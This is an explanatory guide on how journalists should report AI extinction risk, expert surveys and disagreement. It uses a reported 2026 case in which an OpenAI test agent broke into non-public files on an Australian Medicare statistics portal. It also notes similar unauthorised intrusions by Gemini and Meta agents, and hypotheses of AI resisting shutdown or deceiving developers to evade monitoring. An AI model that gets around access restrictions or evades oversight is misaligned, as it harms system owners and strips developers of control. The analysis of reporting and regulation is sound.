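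Whether the speed-up will lead to superintelligence is a forecast, and people who accept METR's figure can still disagree about it. How much danger to accept in return for new medicines is a question of values, which data cannot settle. The choice of remedy depends on all of these and on whether a measure would work. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

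Some disagreements are only about words. According to *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in the AI newsletter Hyperdimensional, some people use "artificial intelligence" to mean better versions of today's language models, while others mean future systems that could do all human intellectual work. The same person may see no need for new laws on better language models but want drastic ones for those future systems.

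Separating questions of fact, forecasts and questions of value helps a writer decide how to treat a dispute. On a question of fact, the article should say which way the evidence points. On a forecast, it should give the range of expert opinion and the reasons behind it. Experts have no special authority over values, so the number of experts who hold a view doesn't determine how much room it deserves.

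### Five positions in late 2026

A summary of a position is fair if the people who hold it would accept the wording. The main positions on advanced AI could read:

- Halt: "Superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Governments should stop anyone from building it until we know how to do so safely."
- Pace: "AI could do enormous good, but it is advancing faster than our ability to control it. Companies should slow down together, because one that slows down alone will be overtaken by less careful rivals."
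- Present harms first: "AI is already costing people their jobs and discriminating against minorities. Governments should deal with these problems before hypothetical ones."
- Institutions set the speed: "AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. We should reform our institutions and make society more resilient."
- Faster: "AI will bring cures and prosperity, and every delay postpones them. If we slow down, China will take the lead."

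Nate Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that the death of everyone on the planet was "the most likely outcome". One detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is aimed at superintelligence, and the word "premature" in its title leaves room for building it later. It would therefore be wrong to write that people like Soares want to ban AI.

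Pacing has support inside the industry. AFP's *Doomsday tech* reports that more than 1,000 technology employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government in July 2026 to support a coordinated slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted such a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. Some people who prioritize present harms also distrust the companies' motives. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects to technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

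The fourth position is the easiest to misreport. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which does not mean it is unimportant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that greater ability alone will transform society. A new drug, for instance, still has to go through years of clinical trials. They want to find out whether those trials could be made faster without becoming less safe.

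Kapoor and colleagues also map their rivals' views, and their labels show how hard it is to pass the fairness test. They describe many AI company heads, and some of the industry's strongest critics, as technological determinists who think superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Few of those people would call themselves that. A reporter could write instead that they "expect superintelligence to change society too quickly for existing institutions to hold it back". Another option is to let people state their own views, as Brookings did in *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, where several scholars address the same question.

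### Why "ethics" and "safety" are not two camps

Reporters often reduce these positions to a quarrel between "AI ethics", which studies present harms, and "AI safety", which studies loss of control. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, trace much of the current hostility to the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause. Researchers already working on AI's harms to society complained that the letter focused too much on speculative risks. Bristow and colleagues accept that the grievances are real but argue that the two groups have much in common and that people's views are too varied to fit two categories.

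Later surveys support them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They judged that five had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The five included inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, as well as dangerous AI capabilities. ("Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so the figure says little about extinction.)

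Bristow and colleagues also point out that companies can exploit stories about uncontrollable AI for profit whether or not the stories are true. An article can therefore report that a warning suits a company without implying that the warning is false. Bristow and colleagues also recommend "surprising validators", people who say publicly when they agree with the other side. A reporter can find some by asking researchers on algorithmic bias about loss of control, and vice versa.

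Their remedies do less to resolve the competition for money and political attention. They suggest that institutions assign different concerns to different teams, but someone still has to decide how large each team should be. An article presenting the two groups as natural allies would hide that dispute.

### What climate reporting got wrong

False balance means giving two positions equal room when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is unequal. In the best-known study of it, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) analysed 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural causes could explain it, although scientists were far less divided. The reporters misinformed their readers by following the professional rule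 of quoting both sides.

Maxwell Boykoff found that false balance on the causes of climate change had largely disappeared from leading American newspapers by 2005–06. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019 and judged that about 90 per cent represented the human contribution accurately, though some conservative newspapers did worse. The accusation that today's press routinely gives false balance on the causes of climate change is therefore mostly out of date.

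The usual remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, a term associated with the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody. Reporters tell readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies, without having to decide who is right. They can still quote a dissenter, as long as they make clear how unusual the view is.

Reporting how many experts take each side may not be enough to prevent false balance, because quoting both sides can apparently weaken the effect of an accurate count. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts took each side on various questions. Participants who also read a comment from an expert on each side distinguished less clearly between issues on which experts largely agreed and issues on which they were split. If 95 experts in 100 agree, the safest course may be to describe the minority's argument in a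 sentence and quote only the majority.

### Why the climate remedy is harder to use for AI

The climate studies compared newspaper coverage with a scientific consensus about warming, which instruments had already measured. Researchers have no such consensus on whether AI could cause extinction, and no measurements to base one on. Giving equal space to a worried and an unworried researcher may therefore be fair in a story about extinction risk from AI, though it would not be in a story about the cause of global warming.

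Time will not settle the argument quickly either. Suppose that one group puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and a reader considers them equally credible. If humanity survives, both groups expected that. The reader's confidence in the second group should rise only to

0.999 / (0.999 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53

or from 50 to 53 per cent. Ten safe years would be almost no evidence about who had been right.

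Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less. This is a reason to be cautious about superforecasters' dates for new abilities, but it doesn't show that they underestimate the danger, since AI could advance quickly and remain under control.

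Writers can still apply weight-of-evidence reporting to opinions by indicating which views are unusual. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine calls the idea of an overthrow so soon an outlier and explains that most people who fear such extreme risks expect them in a few years. When a fact is established, such as that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, writers don't need to find a critic who denies it.

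### What the surveys of experts found

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report on the survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" loss of human power was 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Kestin and Soares note that in 2023 the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

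"Researchers' fear of extinction doubles" would be a poor headline because, although the median estimate doubled, the mean rose by only about 2 percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

The median also hides the disagreement. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. In the 2023 survey, answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). If every researcher had answered 10 per cent, the median would have been the same, but readers would have had much better reason to trust it. (Asking a chatbot is no way out. The paper put the question to 241 language models, which also arrived at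 about 10 per cent, presumably in part because they had learned from people's published estimates.)

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Forecasts of dates varied even more. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2098.

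Only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 people invited replied, and the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. It is unclear whether this optimism raises or lowers their estimates of extinction risk, because people who are optimistic about progress may expect both more benefit and more danger.

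A newer survey, conducted in May and June 2026, asked about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. People may therefore disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one on this scale occurred.

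Individual estimates are even harder to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10 per cent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal view and that he considered the risk from current models low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the estimates of two other researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. The table lists them beside the survey results.

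| Estimate from | Outcome | By when | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | None stated | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | Not stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Median researcher, 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | No date | None | 10% |
| Median expert, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | Rapid progress | 10% |

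The 10 per cent figure appears three times in the table and refers to a different event each time. Journalists easily lose such details. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's deadline as "this decade". The article itself correctly says "within the next decade", so the summary makes the danger sound several years closer.

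Experts also disagree about how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent of researchers in the 2024 survey chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. An October 2026 poll by Cybernews, described in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, found almost 40 per cent of its 103 respondents in favour of slowing development of the most advanced systems, but the sample is too small to show that opinion has changed.

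American adults are much less evenly divided than researchers over the pace of AI development, since only 8 per cent told AP-NORC that it was too slow. Giving equal space to the cases for faster and slower development would therefore reflect researchers' opinions reasonably well but misrepresent the public's. Journalists should say whose opinion they are describing.

### Does a small chance of catastrophe deserve attention?

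In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments work this way, examining many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who has had one would be much worse. By this argument, a risk isn't too speculative to cover just because experts can't agree on its probability.

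Price therefore argues that the burden of proof is unequal. People who want a risk studied need only show that it is credible, while those who want to set it aside must be almost certain that it is not. He accepts that major figures disagree about AI risk and does not say who is right. He mainly criticises the 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He calls its dismissiveness "little short of reckless", because the editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

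Price suggests commercial flying as a crude standard of acceptable risk, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The comparison is shaky, because a flight lasts hours and the AI forecasts cover years or decades, but he doesn't need an exact standard. Even the lowest of the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, 0.08 per cent by 2030 if progress is slow, is about one in 1,250, and few people would board a plane with that chance of a serious accident.

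Critics reply that the numbers mean very little. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could in principle prove them wrong. Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a figure such as 10 per cent sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that has no data behind it. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

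Price anticipates part of this by pointing out that engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they correctly warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather in 1986. He also considers the objection that his principle would let anyone halt anything by imagining a big enough disaster, and he answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. This will not satisfy someone who thinks those probabilities are guesses, because the answer depends on them. The *Challenger* engineers also knew which part might fail and why, whereas nobody has yet built the AI system that might cause extinction.

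The critics have a stronger case about priorities. Price's principle gives a reason to investigate a risk, but it can't determine how much of a regulator's budget or a newspaper's front page the risk should get. It also can't settle which remedy is best, since supporters of faster development can point to possible disasters too, such as an authoritarian government reaching superintelligence first. Price wants the same community to work on both short-term and long-term risks. A writer can accept his argument and cover extinction risk seriously while still leading with fraud.

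### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Communicators sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on topics such as unemployment, with or without a statement of how uncertain they were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from vague verbal statements that the figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect on trust.

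These experiments mostly tested uncertainty about measured quantities, which is an easier case than AI. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges usually had neutral or positive effects on audiences, but that news of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects. An honest article about extinction has to report disagreement, so it may lose some readers' confidence. Hiding the disagreement would be riskier, because readers can easily find an expert who contradicts the article. The experiments suggest giving the spread of estimates in figures, since "experts disagree" could describe a split of 50 to 50 or 99 to 1.

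### A model passage on extinction

A general newspaper could answer the question in about 150 words:

> Nobody knows whether AI could cause human extinction, and experts disagree. Some fear that future systems, far more capable than today's, might pursue goals nobody intended and resist being switched off. Sceptics answer that killing everyone would take many difficult steps in the physical world, such as making and spreading a virus. During a test this year, AI agents broke into another company's computers, which shows that developers can lose track of them but not that they could cause extinction. In a December 2024 survey of about 1,500 AI researchers, a quarter put the chance of extinction, or of humanity permanently losing power, at 25 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or less. These are personal judgements, and most of the researchers invited did not reply.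 Some experts want governments to ban far more capable systems for now. Others want to slow development, prepare institutions, tackle existing harms first, or move faster to gain the benefits sooner.

The model passage begins with the most accurate short answer, that nobody knows. A Bloomberg article, summarised in Greek in Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, also starts with "nobody knows", but then adds "probably not" and warns that the odds are still worryingly high. That addition is a fair reading of the surveys, but the model passage leaves it out because readers can judge for themselves from the figures.

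Each side gets a reason as well as an opinion. The sceptics' reason comes from Eric Xing, a computer scientist and microbiologist, who told Scripps News that making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions. A longer article should add the reply that an AI system might trick people into doing the laboratory work, because in the AI Impacts test an unanswered objection seemed to lower estimates of the risk. The break-in is a fact, so it needs no opposing quotation. Its limits appear in the same sentence as the break-in so that an editor can't easily cut them.

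The survey sentence describes the highest and lowest quarters of the answers instead of the median. It mentions loss of power as well as extinction because the researchers answered a question that covered both, and the two outcomes are very different. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. The date is included so that readers know the answers came before the incidents of 2026. Hubinger's estimate is left out because one employee's opinion would add a striking number without showing how common the view is.

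The remedies come last and in separate sentences, so that readers don't assume that everyone who fears extinction wants a ban. The passage includes "for now" because supporters of a halt would object if it were left out. It gives each of the five positions a few words, but avoids false balance because it doesn't imply that they have equal support. An article with more room should report how many researchers and how many members of the public favour each.

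## Explaining institutions rather than assigning blame

Accounts of AI incidents that assign blame attribute the harm to the character of the people involved, while institutional accounts attribute it to the rules, incentives, duties and checks they worked under. The choice affects what readers think should happen next. If readers blame a reckless executive, replacing the executive may seem enough, but if a rule was missing, the next executive could do the same.

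### Single cases and general conditions

*Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, is the classic work on how news stories lead audiences to assign responsibility. Iyengar showed Americans television news programmes that differed in one report, then asked them what caused the problem it covered and who should solve it. An "episodic" report followed a particular case, such as a family that could not pay its heating bills. A "thematic" report covered general conditions, such as the national poverty rate. Viewers were more likely to hold poor people responsible for poverty after an episodic report, and more likely to hold government or society responsible after a thematic one.

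The pattern did not hold for unemployment, which viewers blamed on the economy whichever kind of report they saw. Iyengar still worried because most American television news was episodic, especially on crime, and he thought this helped politicians escape responsibility for the conditions behind the cases it reported.

Later experiments had mixed results. Kimberly Gross (2008) had people read columns against mandatory minimum prison sentences. A column about one prisoner aroused more sympathy, but a general argument was more persuasive. P. Sol Hart (2011) found that a thematic article on climate change produced more support for government action than an episodic one. But in a Danish experiment by Lene Aarøe (2011), when stories about individuals aroused strong emotion, they moved opinion more than thematic ones did.

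A story about one person can also draw attention to wider conditions if it describes them. Jeff Niederdeppe and colleagues (2011) tested a story about obesity that stressed the person's surroundings. It made liberals, but not conservatives, more likely to see society as a cause of obesity.

None of these experiments was about AI, and the comparison is loose. Viewers of Iyengar's poverty reports blamed the person who was suffering. In a story about an AI incident, they are more likely to blame an executive, a company or a user. That blame may be fair, but it can still distract readers from the conditions that would let the same thing happen elsewhere.

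### The habit of blaming "bad actors"

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on wording, has done the most detailed American research on explaining AI in institutional terms. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a common habit of thought as "bad actors, not rigged systems". People tend to regard AI as an objective tool, so when it does damage they blame whoever used it and overlook the companies and the market that produced it. They then want to control the misusers and see less need to regulate the industry.

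The research involved 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024. Of these, 7,867 took part in three online experiments, in which they read a short message or no message and then rated their agreement with various statements. The rest gave interviews, joined discussion groups or took a pilot survey. According to the methods supplement, the online experiments took place between July 2022 and March 2023, which conflicts with the December 2022 start date. Either way, participants answered well before the AI hacking incidents of 2026.

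The table shows the results that the FrameWorks Institute published, as percentage changes compared with people who read no message.

| Message | Belief measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.0 and −3.2 |
| The same two versions | Biased AI causes harm (two measures) | +2.8 to +7.2 |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4 and −6.2 |
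| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8 |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5 |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0 |
| The same message | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6 |

All the changes were in the direction the researchers wanted, but several were too small to distinguish confidently from chance. The echo metaphor had no significant effect in its simple version, but it did in the version about power. The amplifier metaphor significantly reduced the belief that AI is unbiased, but its effect on beliefs about harm met only a looser standard for significance.

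The experiments compared 32 messages with control groups, and the published figures cover seven of those messages. If the groups were the same size, about 225 people read each message. With so many messages and several outcomes for each, some would probably appear to work by chance.

The figures also measure understanding, not support for policies. The first two experiments asked about measures such as compulsory audits and a right to sue AI companies, but the supplement gives no results for those questions. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, nevertheless claims that presenting AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation. The published evidence for this comes from interviews, in which people who had read about power suggested remedies such as better regulation of the industry. Measuring how many people change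 their minds would require an experiment.

The institute also tested values that a message could appeal to, including fairness, rights and justice. It recommends appealing to justice, which it says helped people see that biased AI harms poor communities and communities of colour. It doesn't report how much better justice did than the alternatives.

#### What the recommended wording leaves out

The institute recommends defining AI as a computer process for "identifying patterns in large amounts of data" and adding that it isn't aware or conscious as people are. In discussion groups and interviews, this explanation reassured people who had thought AI might one day take over. The institute considers that a success because it wants to shift attention from "existential fears" to bias and other social harms.

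The same effect is a problem for anyone writing about loss of control. Software does not need awareness to break into a website, so whether AI is conscious is a separate question from whether it can act against its developers' wishes. The definition also makes AI sound passive, which describes agents poorly. A better definition for an article about agents would be "software that plans and carries out a series of steps, such as searching websites or running programs, to complete a task that someone has given it". This still makes clear that people set the task.

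The institute's social-justice wording may also put off Republicans. Nearly all the messages in its second experiment mention harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities", and the toolkit's closing advice is addressed to "progressive movements". Republicans made up about 40 per cent of the samples, but the supplement doesn't report their answers separately, so an average gain could hide a loss among them. Since the problem a proposal is meant to solve can itself make people respond along party lines, a writer with a mixed audience should test this wording on Republicans before relying on it.

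An explanation that focuses on institutions can still misdescribe what they do. One of the institute's model messages says that health insurers' AI treats patients who have spent less as higher risks and therefore denies them care. This appears to reverse the best-known American case, which calls for a different fix. In that case, an algorithm used past spending to estimate how ill people were. Because Black patients had spent less, it rated them as healthier than they were and offered them less extra help.

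### Six questions for an institutional account

A writer can build an institutional account by answering six questions in order:

1. What happened? State the event, the damage and what nobody knows yet, before any explanation.
2. Who had a duty to prevent or report it? Separate legal duties from voluntary promises and from what people merely expected.
3. What incentive worked against that? Look for costs that fell on whoever did the right thing.
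4. Which check was missing? This could be a monitor, a deadline, an inspector or simply a telephone number.
5. What rule would change it? Say which of the missing checks it would supply.
6. What would that rule cost? Include costs to people other than the company.

The question about incentives is the easiest to answer badly, because writers can easily slip into guessing at motives. Often a writer can show that an incentive existed but not that anyone acted on it, and should then say so. Campaigners are most tempted to skip the question about cost, but readers can't judge a rule without an answer to it, and including one makes the account harder to dismiss as advocacy.

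### The breach of the Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the site and opened non-public files. The transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) describes the site's contents as non-sensitive. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

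OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The documents make it possible to attribute parts of the delay to the people who could have shortened it.

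| Australian dates, 2026 | Days | Situation | Missing or slow check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Neither OpenAI nor the government had identified the breach | Monitoring of the agent and the portal |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew, the government did not | A deadline for reporting |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The news was on its way to the prime minister's office | A direct contact and a rule for passing on urgent reports |
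| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office knew, the public did not | Possibly none, since officials were still investigating |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay before OpenAI told the government as 84 days, but it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the delay was 83 days. It matters more that OpenAI can be said to have withheld the news for at most about a month of that time, so it would be false to say that "OpenAI hid the breach for three months".

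#### Duties and incentives

OpenAI apparently had no specific duty to tell the government. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify the government. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

It is less clear whether OpenAI broke any other law. Australia prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation therefore does not show that the company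 acted lawfully.

Services Australia was responsible for the portal, a dated system whose data the government now wants to move to a better-protected site. An earlier official audit, summarised by CyberMaterial, found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". A fair account of the breach has to include these facts, even though a website's weakness doesn't excuse someone else's agent for breaking in.

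ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the 29 days by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". That may be true, but disclosure was bound to bring bad publicity, and without a deadline the company could spend another week checking without penalty. The timing was also awkward because Marles was in California in early September to discuss cooperation on advanced AI with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. These facts show that there was an incentive to wait, but not that anyone acted on it.

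The tabled messages show that government staff also worried about timing, because OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to. OpenAI had sent its email to the wrong place, a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, but the agency was still responsible for recognising the warning. Its cybersecurity team found the email about 36 hours later.

#### The proposed rule and its costs

In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. He said companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (when an AI system acts against its developer's intentions). But the recommendation only advises the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations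 on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, so it would be wrong to say that Australia now requires AI companies to report incidents.

A deadline would have shortened the 29 days, but not the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. Finding a breach sooner requires better monitoring. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online when it should not. A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties wants independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Outsiders would then rely less on a company's word, but the experts would need access to trade secrets and might become too close to the companies.

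Reporting also has drawbacks. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of test and training runs, and at that scale a vague duty to report "misaligned behaviour" could overwhelm officials with trivial cases. Reports may also describe unrepaired weaknesses, so the government would have to store them securely. Heavy penalties could discourage companies from searching their old records, as OpenAI did to find this breach. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. That would make them less reluctant to search, but it might also let a careless company off too lightly.

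### Comparing the delay with reporting laws in New York and California

Two American states set deadlines that look like obvious standards for comparison. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. A writer could easily produce this sentence:

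- "OpenAI took 83 days to report a breach that New York would make it report within 72 hours."

The sentence uses the wrong starting point. The deadlines run from when a developer learns of an incident, not from when it happens, so the right comparison is 29 days, about twice California's limit and nearly ten times New York's.

The laws also cover much less than their names suggest. California counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over it as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows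 a materially higher catastrophic risk. Amendments have brought New York's definition close to California's.

The Medicare breach injured nobody, and public accounts describe an agent that got around the portal's restrictions, not one that deceived OpenAI. It would therefore probably have fallen outside both laws, even if the portal had belonged to a state government. Reports under these laws also go to state officials and not to the organisation whose system an AI agent has entered. An accurate comparison would be:

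- "OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days after finding the breach. New York and California set deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days for reporting the most serious AI incidents, but their laws would probably not have covered this one."

Australia already has a closer precedent in its duty to report ransomware payments within 72 hours, described in Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*. A payment is easy to recognise, but a company may need days to work out what an agent did. Any new Australian rule will therefore have to specify whether the reporting period begins when a company first suspects a breach or when it confirms one. If it begins at confirmation, a company could spend four weeks validating a suspected breach and still report on time.

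### A blaming account and an institutional one

A columnist who wanted to blame someone for the breach might write:

> OpenAI's rogue AI hacked Medicare, and its bosses covered it up for three months. Sam Altman even met Australia's deputy prime minister and kept quiet. Until these people pay for what they did, nobody's medical records are safe.

An institutional account of about the same event could read:

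> In June an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into non-public files on a website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The company did not notice for almost eight weeks, then took another four to tell the government, in an email to a public mailbox. It says it was checking the facts, and no law set it a deadline. Officials took nine more days to tell the prime minister's office. The government wants to make companies report such incidents but has not decided how quickly. A short deadline would bring earlier warnings, but also more false alarms for companies and officials to investigate.

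The columnist's version is more exciting but gets several things wrong. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for most of the three months, and the portal held no medical records. The phrase "kept quiet" also implies that Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles on 1 September. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that he did not mention it at the meeting, but does not establish whether he knew.

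The phrase "rogue AI" also assigns blame, in this case to the software. The government used it in its media release, and Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Such wording is vivid, but it leaves out the people who set the agent's task, gave it internet access and ran it without the usual safeguards. A writer can mention these people without implying that anyone ordered the breach, for example by writing "an AI agent that OpenAI was testing".

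The institutional version still reflects badly on OpenAI, since it states both of the company's delays and the use of a public mailbox. It also raises the unresolved question of how much time companies should have to report. It is unknown whether this version would make readers more likely to support a reporting law, because the experiments by Iyengar, his successors and the FrameWorks Institute tested other kinds of text. Angry readers might well support the law too.

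### Whether institutional accounts excuse people

One objection to this approach is that institutions consist of people, some of whom choose badly. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related "problem of many hands", in which many officials contribute to a decision and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. A writer who concludes that "the system failed" can make this problem worse. The FrameWorks Institute's toolkit recommends moving blame from individual bad actors to unjust systems. Taken literally, that advice would excuse an executive who read a clear warning and ignored it.

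Safety researchers use the "substitution test", which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise, to separate institutional causes from individual fault. Investigators imagine a different person with similar training in the same position. If that person would probably have done the same, punishing the original one will not prevent a repeat. The individual's choice matters more if most people would have acted differently.

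The test also works for companies. Google has acknowledged that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May, and Meta has disclosed a similar incident, according to Mynavi News. When agents from three developers behave similarly, the industry's testing practices explain it better than one firm's character. OpenAI's handling of the notification is harder to excuse. It could have telephoned the Australian government, and it had a month to find the right person. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, Altman conceded that the company had problems with its protocols.

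Explaining institutions and assigning blame can lead to the same law. The Australian review proposed considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. This would be a new rule intended to let a court blame a particular company.

### Whether campaigns need an opponent

Organisers also object that people rarely protest against an incentive structure. The American activist Saul Alinsky advised campaigners in 1971 to pick a target and "personalize it". In *Talking Politics* (1992), the sociologist William Gamson argued more carefully that people act together when they feel that someone has done them an injustice, and that their anger fades if they attribute the harm to abstract forces. The message test in *UK Compass* also favoured messages that named who was responsible.

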